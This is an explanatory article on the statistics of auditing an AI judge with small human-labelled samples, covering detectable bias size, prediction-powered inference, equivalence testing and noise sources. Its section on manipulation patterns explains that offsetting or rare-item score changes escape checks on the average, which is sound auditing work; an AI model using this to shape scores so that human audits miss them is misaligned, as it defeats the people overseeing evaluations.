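# How large a manipulation of an AI judge small human samples can reveal

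## The judge, the human sample and the difference between them

An AI judge is a model whose scores or verdicts stand in for human evaluation. Most judges are large language models (LLMs) that read grading instructions and an answer from another AI system, then return a mark. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the common kinds of output: a score, a choice between two answers, a ranking, a pick from several options, or a written critique. A judge that returns a number is also called a learned metric.

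Developers use AI judges because human grading is slow and expensive, especially when only experts can do it. But judges make mistakes, and scoring more answers does not average them out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer and so reports 100% accuracy for any system. In the paper's milder worked example, a judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. The judge's average score then overstates the accuracy of any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any system above that.

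Users of judges therefore ask people to grade a small part of the same material. The team in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) runs a judge over explanations for recommended titles and sends about 300 explanations to human reviewers every week. For *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), annotators rated 198 answers, a 5% sample, on a scale from 1 to 5, with three annotators per answer. Kim (2026) observes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers do not usually justify the size of their validation samples, and that many label whichever items are convenient.

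### Bias and noise in five items

A human label is a score or verdict that a person gives to an item the judge has also scored. The difference, D, is the judge's score minus the human label on the same item. Here are five made-up answers with scores from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Judge | Human | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

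The bias is the average of D over all the items of interest. If these five are the whole collection, the bias is 2 divided by 5, or +0.4, which means the judge scores answers 0.4 points higher than people do on average. The noise is the spread of D from item to item, usually measured by the standard deviation. This is the square root of the average squared distance between each item's D and the average D. For the five answers, it is about 1.02 points.

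Bias and noise can change separately. If every judge score in the table were one point lower, every D would also fall by one point, so the bias would fall from +0.4 to −0.6 and the noise would stay at 1.02. A judge that always scored exactly one point too high would have a bias of 1 and no noise.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) provide a real pair of cases in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. Their judge accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos, and its instructions contained four worked examples. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the examples. With two accepts and two rejects as examples, the judge made 40 false accepts and 42 false rejects on 200 human-labelled answers. If an accept counts as 1 and a reject as 0, that is a bias of −0.01, with a lot of noise. With three accepts and one reject, the judge made 66 false accepts and only 7 false rejects. It accepted 86.0%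 of the answers, while people accepted 56.5%, a bias of +0.295. Yet this more biased version made fewer mistakes overall, disagreeing with people on 73 answers rather than 82.

All of this assumes that the human label is correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. The two annotators in the video study agreed on 85% of the answers in this dataset, and a second LLM settled the rest. Some of D therefore comes from human inconsistency.

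### What a test on a random sample can report

In practice people label only a few items, so the bias over the whole collection stays unknown. The average D in the sample is an estimate of that bias, and it depends on which items are selected. Suppose someone labels only two of the five answers above. Across the ten possible pairs, the average D ranges from −0.5 to +1.5, and two pairs give a negative average, which has the wrong sign. The average over all ten pairs is exactly +0.4, the same as the bias over all five answers. Any one random sample can mislead, but random selection doesn't make the estimates too high or too low on average, and we can calculate the size of their typical error.

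Selection by hand gives no such assurance. Someone who starts by labelling the short answers learns mainly how the judge treats short answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, therefore requires random selection for the statistical corrections in his software package, evalstats. The weekly sample of 300 explanations is deliberately not random, because the team favours newer titles, where it expects trouble. That may be sensible for catching new failures, but the sample's unweighted average describes newer titles more than the whole catalogue.

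A statistical test is a rule, fixed before anyone looks at the labels, for deciding whether the sample shows that the judge is biased. If the average D is further from zero than a set threshold, the test finds a bias. Otherwise, the sample has not shown one. Even with an unbiased judge, the average will sometimes cross the threshold, because an unlucky draw may contain several answers that the judge happened to overrate. The false alarm rate is the probability that the test finds a bias when there is none. It is usually set at 5%, two-sided, which means that the test can find a judge too generous or too harsh, and the probabilities of the two kinds of false alarm add up to 5%.

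Power is the probability that the test detects a bias of a given size when that bias exists. Power increases with the size of the bias, so the same test will detect a large bias almost every time and a tiny one hardly more often than it gives a false positive. Researchers often plan for 80% power, and call the smallest bias that a test detects with that power the minimum detectable shift. The test will still miss a bias of that size in about one sample in five. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the judge is sound, unless we know which biases the test had the power to detect.

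The number of labels needed depends on how large the bias is relative to the noise. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) started with five essays and added five at a time until a 95% interval for the judge's average bias excluded zero. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by US students learning English, five essays were enough for nearly every combination of model, prompt and grading criterion. Elsewhere the bias was small relative to the variation between essays, and in some cases even the full set of essays did not reveal a bias. The figure of five is probably too low, because the intervals came from the bootstrap, a method that resamples the data, and Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow in samples of fewer than 100.

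The 5% false-alarm rate also holds only for a single test. A team that watches its judge continuously may test again with each new label, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran such a repeated 5% test on streams of scores in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

In the running example, a judge scores 100,000 answers from 1 to 5, with fractions allowed. People label 200 randomly chosen answers (0.2%), and D has a standard deviation of 1 point. The test is two-sided, with a 5% false alarm rate and a target power of 80%.

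### Four patterns of manipulation

Manipulation is a deliberate change to the judge's scores. Someone might edit the grading instructions, replace the model, or train it to reward a certain phrase. Whether a human sample reveals the change depends less on how it was made than on how it is spread across the items. The table applies four hypothetical changes to the running example, each to a judge that had no bias before.

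| Pattern | Change to the scores | Effect on the average of all 100,000 | Changed answers to expect among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | Every answer gains 0.2 | +0.2 | 200 |
| Shift in one subgroup | 10,000 answers on medicine gain 0.5 | +0.05 | 20 |
| Offsetting shifts | 50,000 answers from model A gain 0.3, 50,000 from model B lose 0.3 | 0 | 200 |
| Shift on rare items | 500 answers with a certain phrase gain 2 | +0.01 | 1 |

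A uniform shift is the easiest for a sample to reveal, because it affects every labelled answer. Ordinary bias is often uniform, as it was when the worked examples in the video study were mostly accepts. A routine upgrade can also cause a uniform shift. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The move from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6, two releases of an open model, made the judge more lenient towards all proposals, by 0.23 standard deviations for weak ones, 0.37 for middling ones and 0.41 for strong ones.

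When a judge's scores shift in only one subgroup, most of the labels don't help detect it. In the table, 180 of the 200 labelled answers are not about medicine, so a half-point change in the medical answers averages out to a twentieth of a point across the sample. Differences between groups are also common in judges that haven't been manipulated. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which a measure of agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same task. Arawjo examined the consequences of such differences in 860 ELLIPSE essays on four topics. On average, six LLM judges overrated essays on "Being busy" by 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and underrated those on distance learning by 0.06. A test on the raw judge scores then indicated a difference in quality between topics that chance alone would produce in about 2 of 10,000 studies, although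 the scores of trained human raters showed no significant difference.

Shifts that offset each other don't show in the average, however many answers people label. In the table, the change affects all 200 labelled answers, but the gains and losses cancel, and a comparison of the two models is wrong by 0.6 points. Zhang and Yang found this pattern when they replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4. The new version was stricter on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on middling and strong ones, by 0.20 and 0.43. Over the whole pool it looked stricter by 0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They compared one version with another rather than with people, but the same cancellation would affect a test on average D.

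Rare items are like a subgroup but much smaller, so the sample of 200 will contain about one of the 500 altered answers, and possibly none. A judge can fail on such items even if nobody has tampered with it. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be acceptable and the other not. About 5.5% of the pairs are faulty. LLMs that had to choose a sentence from each pair agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of pairs but found only 9 to 20% of the faulty ones, while a single human judge found 47%.

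None of these real cases involved an attempt to deceive, but the same shifts made on purpose would produce the same D values. A human sample can therefore show that the judge's scores have moved away from people's, but not whether someone intended it. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of who changed the instructions and when. Intent does affect which pattern to expect, because a manipulator who knows that people will check the average has good reason to prefer offsetting or rare changes, whereas accidental changes are not chosen to pass that check.

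### Biased, changed, or wrongly corrected

Three questions about a judge sound alike and need different evidence. Is the judge biased? Has it changed? And is the corrected average right?

The first compares the current judge with people, and a test on average D addresses it directly. The second compares the judge with its own past. A judge can be consistent and still badly biased. Among the 21 models in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), high consistency on repeated trials often hid a severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. A change in a judge can also be an improvement. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than its predecessor but separated sound proposals from flawed ones more sharply.

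Agreement with people can also fall when the judge has not changed. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how this can happen when the cases a judge receives differ from those of a month ago. To tell a change in the judge from a change in the cases, Li sets aside a fixed collection of items with human labels and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Since the items and labels stay the same, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another without notifying the monitoring system, scores on most grading criteria rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 (roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5). The human labels do not affect the size of such a change, but they are needed to tell whether the judge has moved towards people or away from them.

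The third question arises because users often keep a biased judge and adjust its overall average by the bias estimated from the human labels, which is called average correction. This can make the average accurate while leaving the judge just as biased. Arawjo demonstrates this with synthetic scores for two versions of a feedback tool, one of which writes more plainly and briefly. The simulated judge rewards length, and its raw scores put the plain version 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale, when it was actually 1.5 points ahead. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate put the plain version 1.43 points ahead, although the judge still rewarded length on every item.

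In the running example, a judge that has always scored 0.3 points too high is biased but has not changed, and its users can get a correct average by subtracting an accurate estimate of the bias. The judge with offsetting shifts has a correct overall average without any adjustment, but anyone who uses its scores to choose between model A and model B will misjudge the difference between them by 0.6 points.

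## The smallest uniform shift a sample can reveal

A uniform shift changes the average D but not the noise, so whether a sample reveals it depends on how much the sample average varies by chance. The average D over n randomly chosen items has a standard deviation of σ_D/√n, called the standard error. In the running example this is 1/√200, or about 0.071 points.

The test should raise a false alarm for only 5% of samples from an unbiased judge. Averages of many differences follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) curve, and 5% of that curve lies more than 1.96 standard errors from its centre. The test therefore reports a bias when the sample average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 0.139 points here. Now suppose the judge has a true bias of exactly 0.139. About half of all samples will give a smaller average, and the test will miss the bias in those. To cut the misses to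 20%, the true bias has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 20% of a normal curve lies more than 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Adding the two distances gives the formula:

minimum detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D / √n = 2.8 × σ_D / √n

With 200 labels and a σ_D of 1, the smallest uniform shift the sample can reveal is 0.198 points. The sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) use the same sum of two normal values. The table lists the smallest shift for other sample sizes and noise levels.

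| Human labels | σ_D = 0.5 | σ_D = 1 | σ_D = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The detectable shift shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many. With a σ_D of 1, detecting a shift of 0.2 takes 197 labels and detecting 0.1 takes 785. The size of the collection hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. A sample of 200 labels would work about as well for ten million answers as for 100,000.

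Stricter standards raise the minimum detectable shift. With 200 labels, requiring 90% power raises it from 0.20 to 0.23, and requiring a 1% false alarm rate at 80% power raises it to 0.24.

The formula also treats σ_D as known, but in practice it is estimated from the labels. With 25 labels, the estimate is typically off by about 14%, and Student's t-test, which allows for this error, has a minimum detectable shift of 0.58 rather than 0.56. By 200 labels, the difference is negligible.

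*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* offers a rough check on the formula. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, graded school essays on a scale from 1 to 6. On average, it scored them 0.39 points too low with a short prompt and only 0.05 too low with the full grading rubric. The spreads and agreement figures in the paper imply a σ_D of about 0.80 for the short prompt and 0.86 for the rubric. For 80% power, the formula requires 33 labels to detect the larger bias and about 2,300 to detect the smaller one. In the data, the interval for the average bias first excluded zero at 20 essays with the short prompt. With the rubric, it did so at 515 essays in one part of the collection and at 1,460 in the other. These numbers are lower than the formula's because the procedure stopped at the first success and did not require 80% of samples to succeed.

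The methods above measure the judge's total bias, which is not always the size of the manipulation. Suppose a judge has always scored 0.2 points too low and someone raises every score by 0.2. The average D is now zero, so a test against zero will not detect the change. Detecting it requires a measurement from before the change. If people label 200 answers before the change and a different 200 after it, both averages contain sampling error, and the minimum detectable shift rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Getting back to 0.20 takes 393 labels in each sample, according to the two-group formula in Chen and colleagues' paper. Having both versions of the judge score the same items, as Li did with his fixed collection, avoids most of this extra labeling.

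### Pass/fail verdicts

When the judge returns pass or fail, D has three possible values. It is +1 when the judge passes an answer that people fail (a false pass), −1 when the judge fails an answer that people pass (a false fail), and 0 when they agree. Let f₊ be the share of all items that are false passes, and f₋ the share that are false fails. The bias is f₊ − f₋. Squaring D turns both kinds of error into 1, so the average of D² is f₊ + f₋, the total rate of disagreement. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it equals the average of D² minus the square of the average D:

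σ_D² = f₊ + f₋ − (f₊ − f₋)²

If the judge and people disagree on 20% of items, half in each direction, the variance is 0.20 and σ_D is 0.447. The smallest bias that a sample of 100 labels can reveal is then 12.5 percentage points, falling to 8.9 points with 200 labels and 4.0 with 1,000. These figures are approximate because a shift in the verdicts will also change the rate of disagreement.

Error rates are often given instead as shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers. In Lee and colleagues' example, the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If 75% of the answers are correct, false passes make up 7.5% of all items (30% of 25%), and so do false fails (10% of 75%). σ_D is then √0.15, or 0.387, and 200 labels can reveal a bias as small as 7.7 points.

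People and the judge should grade the same items, because this reduces the number needed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates the reduction for a related problem, comparing a language model with a compressed copy of itself. When both models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference is roughly the rate at which one is right and the other wrong. With separate samples, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. Across 1,707 comparisons from public records, using the same questions reduced the number required by a factor of 4.2. For a judge with 20% balanced disagreement and a pass rate of 70%, the variance would be 0.42 with separate samples and 0.20 with shared ones, so separate samples would need about twice as many items.

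The normal approximation is unreliable when there are few disagreements. At a 20% disagreement rate, 25 labels contain about five. Even if all five were false passes, an exact test would not find a bias, because an unbiased judge would make all five errors in the same direction 6.25% of the time. Six errors in the same direction would be enough. This exact test is a version of McNemar's test, which compares paired pass/fail verdicts using only the items on which they differ. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses McNemar's test to look for biases in LLM decisions and calculates the minimum detectable effect at 80% power. The 52 biases it found ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The smallest came from experiments with larger samples or less stringent corrections for multiple testing.

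### What the unlabelled answers add

In the running example, the judge has also scored 99,800 answers that nobody has labelled. We can use those scores to check whether the labelled sample is typical, but not to learn what people would have thought of the unlabelled answers.

Suppose human labels have a standard deviation σ_H of 1.2 points, the judge's scores have a standard deviation σ_J of 1.0, and the correlation ρ between them is 0.6. The variance of the difference is then σ_H² + σ_J² − 2ρσ_Hσ_J = 1.44 + 1.00 − 1.44 = 1.00, the noise we have assumed throughout. When the judge scores an answer one point higher, the human label is higher by ρσ_H/σ_J = 0.72 points on average, so D rises by 0.28 points. If the labelled answers have an average judge score of 3.6, while the average for all 100,000 is 3.5, we should expect the sample to overstate the bias by 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028 points, which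 we can subtract from the estimate.

After this adjustment, the only noise left is the part of the human labels that a straight line through the judge's scores does not predict. Its standard deviation is

σ_H × √(1 − ρ²) = 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

This is the noise floor for any straight-line adjustment, only 4% below the original 1.00. The next table compares three ways of estimating the same bias.

| Estimate of the bias | Noise | Labels to detect a shift of 0.2 | Shift detectable with 200 labels |
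|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average over all answers minus the human average in the sample | 1.20 | 283 | 0.24 |
| Average D in the sample | 1.00 | 197 | 0.20 |
| Average D, adjusted for the sample's judge scores | 0.96 | 181 | 0.19 |

The gain is small because the average D already uses the judge's score on every labelled item, which provides most of the benefit before any adjustment. Recent work on combining human labels with model scores suggests that much larger savings are possible, but it estimates the average human score, and its baseline is a study with human labels alone, as in the table's top row.

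Chen and colleagues study this kind of estimate, known as prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, it takes the average model score over the unlabelled items and adds the average of human label minus model score from the labelled ones. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the model scores by a weight chosen to minimise the variance, which plays the same role as the 0.72 above. To detect a change of Δ in the average human score, let S be Δ/2.8. Human labels alone require n = σ_H²/S². With N unlabelled items that have model scores, the requirement is

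n ≥ [σ_H² − S²N + √((σ_H² − S²N)² + 4S²Nσ_H²(1 − ρ²))] / (2S²)

When N is much larger than n, this reduces to the human-only number multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.6 therefore cuts the number of labels needed by about 36%, from 283 to 181 in the table.

Chen and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated data and found that 10 to 20 unlabelled items per labelled one are enough to get most of the gain. The running example has 499 per labelled item. The gain also depends heavily on the correlation, as their medical examples show. In a study of pancreas cells, a predictor with a ρ² of 0.97 cut the requirement from 785 labels to 325, even though there were only 500 unlabelled cells. For blood pressure, with a ρ² of 0.26, the requirement fell from 187 to 142. For melanoma, present in 1.8% of skin images, it fell only from 1,334 to 1,296. The image model could rank suspicious images reasonably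 well, but its scores explained less than 5% of the variance in the outcome. A judge that screens for rare failures could easily have the same problem.

Kim derives a formula for human evaluation in which the judge scores all N items and people label a single random sample of n. Let n* be the number of labels the study would need without a judge. Written in terms of n, Kim's condition is

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²)]

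In Kim's main example, a study needs the precision of 200 human labels, and the judge's scores explain 70% of the variance in people's scores (ρ² = 0.70). If the judge scores 2,000 items, 65 human labels are enough. If it scores only 400, the study needs 93. Extra judge scores have diminishing returns, because the number of human labels can't fall below 1 − ρ² times the number needed without the judge, which is 60 here. Extra scores help very little when the judge is poor. If a study needs the precision of 100 human labels and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the judge's scores from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed from 95 to 92. At a ρ² of 0.8, it reduces them from 33 to 25.

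The value of ρ² has to come from a pilot study, and an overestimate would make the planned sample too small. If the true ρ² in the main example were 0.5 rather than 0.7, the 65 labels would give the precision of about 126 labels, not 200.

In the running example, where ρ² is 0.36, cutting the sample from 200 labels to 128 would raise the smallest detectable shift from 0.20 points to 0.24, even though 128 labels should be enough by Kim's formula. The adjustment saves only about 16 labels in 200 compared with the plain average D.

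The adjustment saves more labels when the judge's scores vary more than their correlation with human labels justifies. If σ_J were 2.0 instead of 1.0, with the same correlation, σ_D would be 1.60, and the adjustment would still reduce it to 0.96, saving 64% of the labels. Lee and colleagues' pass/fail judge is an intermediate case, in which 75% of answers are correct and the judge's verdicts also have a correlation of 0.6 with people's. There, the adjustment lowers the noise from 0.387 to 0.346, which saves 20% of the labels.

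### When there are very few labels

The adjustment needs a slope (0.72 in the running example), and an auditor has to estimate it from the labelled items. In a small sample, the error in the slope can add more noise than the adjustment removes. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate when this happens. For normally distributed data and a very large number of unlabelled items, PPI++ improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between labels and model scores, ignoring its sign, is greater than

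1/√(n − 2)

PPI++ improves on the human labels alone only if the correlation between the model scores and the human labels exceeds 0.24 with 20 labels, or 0.07 with 200. Some analysts use cross-fitting, which splits the labels in two, estimates the slope on each half and applies it to the other. Each slope then comes from half as many labels, so the correlation must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the total number of labels. With 20 labels, that threshold is 0.35. If the model scores are pure noise, PPI++ always does slightly worse than the human labels alone. With 20 labels, its variance is about 5% higher without cross-fitting and 11% higher with it.

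Most judges will pass this condition, but its baseline is again a study without a judge. To compare the adjustment with the average D instead, we put the correlation between D and the judge's scores into the same formula. That correlation is 0.28 in the running example, so the adjustment starts to help at about 15 labels. It lowers the variance by only 2% at 20 labels and by 7% at 200.

A more serious problem is that the reported uncertainty can be too small, which causes extra false alarms in a test for bias. Without cross-fitting, the usual formula treats the estimated slope as exact. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting interval is always narrower than the one from human labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. They tested this on data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With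 20 labels, 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

Arawjo's evalstats package reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and he advises at least 30 for each condition under comparison. He also recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which the judge's scores were worth about 1.5 times the human labels in his simulations. He considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. Intervals that meet these minimums are trustworthy but can still be wide. With a σ_D of 1, the minimum detectable shift is about 0.72 points with 15 labels and 0.51 with 30, so a manipulation that raised every score by a third of a point would usually go undetected with either number of labels.

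### Why barely significant shifts look too large

A test with 200 labels and a σ_D of 1 detects a bias only if the sample average is at least 0.139 points from zero. If the true bias is 0.05, a sample that estimates it accurately is not significant, and any significant estimate is at least about 2.8 times too large. The table shows this overstatement for several true biases.

| True bias | Chance that the test finds it | Average size of the estimate when it does |
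|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 29% | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 81% | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 99% | 0.30 |

Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) examines it in clinical trials and shows that it depends only on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error, so it falls as power rises. At 13% power, the average significant estimate is about 2.9 times the true effect. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) adds that when power is below 50%, confidence intervals selected for significance contain the true value less often than they should.

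A stricter test makes the exaggeration worse. For the judge with a true bias of 0.10, lowering the false alarm rate to 1% raises the average statistically significant estimate from 0.18 to 0.22.

An auditor who finds a shift of 0.15 points with 200 labels should therefore be more confident that the judge is biased than that the bias is 0.15 points. The simplest remedy is to label a fresh random sample and estimate the size of the bias from that, whether or not the new result is significant. Teams that audit regularly can also record every estimate, because the average of only those that raised an alarm will overstate the judge's bias.

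### What a passed test shows

Suppose instead that 200 labels give an average D of +0.10. This is below the threshold of 0.139, so the judge passes. But the 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.04 to +0.24, so the data are compatible with both no bias and a bias of 0.2. A report that says only "no significant bias" and omits the interval would not show readers that a bias this large is possible.

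Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, reports that 108 articles in one psychology journal contained the words "no effect", and that almost all of them mistakenly based this conclusion on a non-significant result. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is smaller than some limit. The researcher picks a limit L in advance and runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a bias of +L or more and one to rule out a bias of −L or less. If both are significant at the 5% level, the bias is probably within the limit. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −L and +L. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test places its 5% error in one tail.

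With 200 labels and an average D of +0.10, the 90% interval runs from −0.02 to +0.22, so we can't conclude that the bias is below 0.2. If the average had been +0.05, the interval would have run from −0.07 to +0.17, and the judge would have met the limit.

How many labels does certification need? For the 90% interval to fit, the sample average has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the limit. If the true bias is zero, the average can miss this range on either side, so 80% power leaves a 10% chance of failure in each direction. The corresponding normal value is 1.28. The limit must therefore be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors from zero, which gives

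n = (2.93 × σ_D / L)²

The table uses σ_D = 1 and unrounded normal values. Its last column is for a judge with a small real bias, equal to half the limit.

| Limit | Labels to detect a bias of this size | Labels to certify a smaller bias, true bias zero | Labels to certify, true bias half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88 | 96 | 275 |
| 0.2 | 197 | 215 | 619 |
| 0.1 | 785 | 857 | 2,474 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 3,426 | 9,893 |

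For an unbiased judge, certification needs only about 9% more labels than detection. A slightly biased judge is much harder to certify because its true bias is closer to the limit. As the bias approaches the limit, the number of labels needed grows without bound.

Pass/fail verdicts need large samples as well. With 20% balanced disagreement, it takes about 4,280 labels to certify that the judge's pass rate is within 2 percentage points of the human pass rate. Singh gives a similar example, in which two compressed versions of one model answered 1,000 mathematics questions and differed by 0.58 points in accuracy. On 17.7% of the questions, one version was right and the other wrong, and his formula requires 2,730 questions to certify a difference below 2 points. But the formula uses 0.84 where Lakens uses 1.28, which allows a 20% chance of failure on each side instead of 10%, so the power is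 about 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,780 questions, so 1,000 were too few by either count. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had set a numerical limit on the difference in advance.

Equivalence can be hard to certify with a small sample. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test for whether an LLM can stand in for human annotators. In a simulation, the equivalence version of the test wrongly passed unequal models less than 5% of the time, as intended. But it passed truly equal models in only 7% of runs with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

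Equivalence is easier to certify when the limit is wide. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), annotators compared 250 pairs of texts on a 5-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. All the average ratings were within 0.06 of 3, and all eight equivalence tests succeeded with a limit of 0.30, fixed beforehand. Whether 0.30 is small enough depends on what the ratings are for.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a limit should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That is less suitable for auditing a judge, because the limit would depend on the budget. A team with only 25 labels could set a limit of 0.59 points and certify most judges, including one biased enough to change which of two similar models looked better. A more useful limit comes from the decision the scores will inform. If a developer will release a model only when its average score is at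 least 4.0, and the judge gives it 4.15, the bias that matters is 0.15 points. Certifying that an unbiased judge is within that limit takes 381 labels, nearly twice as many as the running example has.

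## Sources of noise in the comparison

Every sample size above depends on the noise, σ_D, which has three parts. The judge may misjudge a particular answer in a way that it would repeat on every run. It may return a different score when it grades the same answer again, because most language models choose their words partly at random. And another person might have given the answer a different label. If these errors are independent, their variances add up:

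σ_D² = σ_item² + σ_run² + σ_rater²

In the running example, σ_D² is 1. Suppose the raters contribute 0.49 and the judge 0.51, of which 0.44 comes from errors on particular items and 0.07 from run-to-run randomness.

### How large each part is

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school examination, three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' biases ranged from +30 to −189 points. With each judge's bias subtracted, the remaining error was similar across judges, at 153 to 180 points. The judges' individual reactions to particular essays had a variance of 3,471, and differences between repeated runs had a variance of 1,877. When three runs are averaged, these two sources explain only about a sixth of σ_D². The rest combines the human graders' errors with errors shared by all 12 judges, and the two can't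 be separated because each essay has only one human score.

Two trained raters scored each essay in a second collection in his study, the English-language ASAP essays. On one set, scored from 1 to 6, the typical gap between their scores was 0.63 points. If both raters are equally noisy, each contributes 0.63/√2, or about 0.45 points.

Run-to-run randomness is easier to measure, since it only takes repeated calls. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to score answers to 29 tasks 50 times each. In *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025), ChatGPT graded medical answers in five separate sessions. The table shows each result rescaled to the four-point range of the running example.

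| Part of the noise | Source | Standard deviation as measured | On a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Sunkavalli, ENEM | 43 points out of 1,000 | 0.17 |
| Repeated runs | Yagubyan | 0.60 on a scale from 1 to 10 | 0.27 |
| Repeated runs | *ChatGPT for automated grading* | 1.29 marks out of 10 | 0.52 |
| Judge's reaction to particular items, relative to other judges | Sunkavalli, ENEM | 59 points out of 1,000 | 0.24 |
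| One trained human rater | Sunkavalli, ASAP | 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 6 | 0.36 |
| Whole difference, σ_D | Sunkavalli, ENEM | 153 to 180 points out of 1,000 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Whole difference, σ_D | *ChatGPT for automated grading* | 1.55 marks out of 10 | 0.62 |

The 0.07 in the running example is the square of Yagubyan's figure. Much of this randomness comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. Yagubyan's judges also chose the better of two answers, and on average 13.6% of their verdicts differed from their own majority verdict. At temperature zero, this fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Verdicts are much less stable on some tasks. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

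Averaging many runs of the judge removes the noise between runs, but the gain is small when the comparison is with people. In the running example, it would lower the minimum detectable shift from 0.198 to 0.191. Averaging also does not reduce the bias, and Sunkavalli concludes that replication "sharpens a biased estimate". *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as between ten runs of one judge.

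How much human raters disagree depends heavily on the task. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), raters scored interpretations of what people had said on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.49 to 0.55. About half of the variation in single ratings therefore came from something other than the responses. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 responses, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967, so rater noise could hardly explain a gap between the judge and the humans. The running example falls between these two cases, with a single-rating reliability of 0.66.

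Having an AI judge score the same items repeatedly is no substitute for measuring how much people disagree. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) found that repeated LLM ratings varied less than ratings from different people, and that the items on which the LLM's ratings varied most were often not the ones people disagreed on.

### More items or more raters per item

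Suppose K people rate each of n items and the judge scores each item once. The variance of the average D is then

(σ_item² + σ_run² + σ_rater²/K) / n

Extra items reduce every term in the brackets, while extra raters reduce only the last one. For a fixed number of ratings, one rating per item is therefore always best for this purpose.

| Items | Ratings per item | Total ratings | Minimum detectable shift |
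|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 0.17 |

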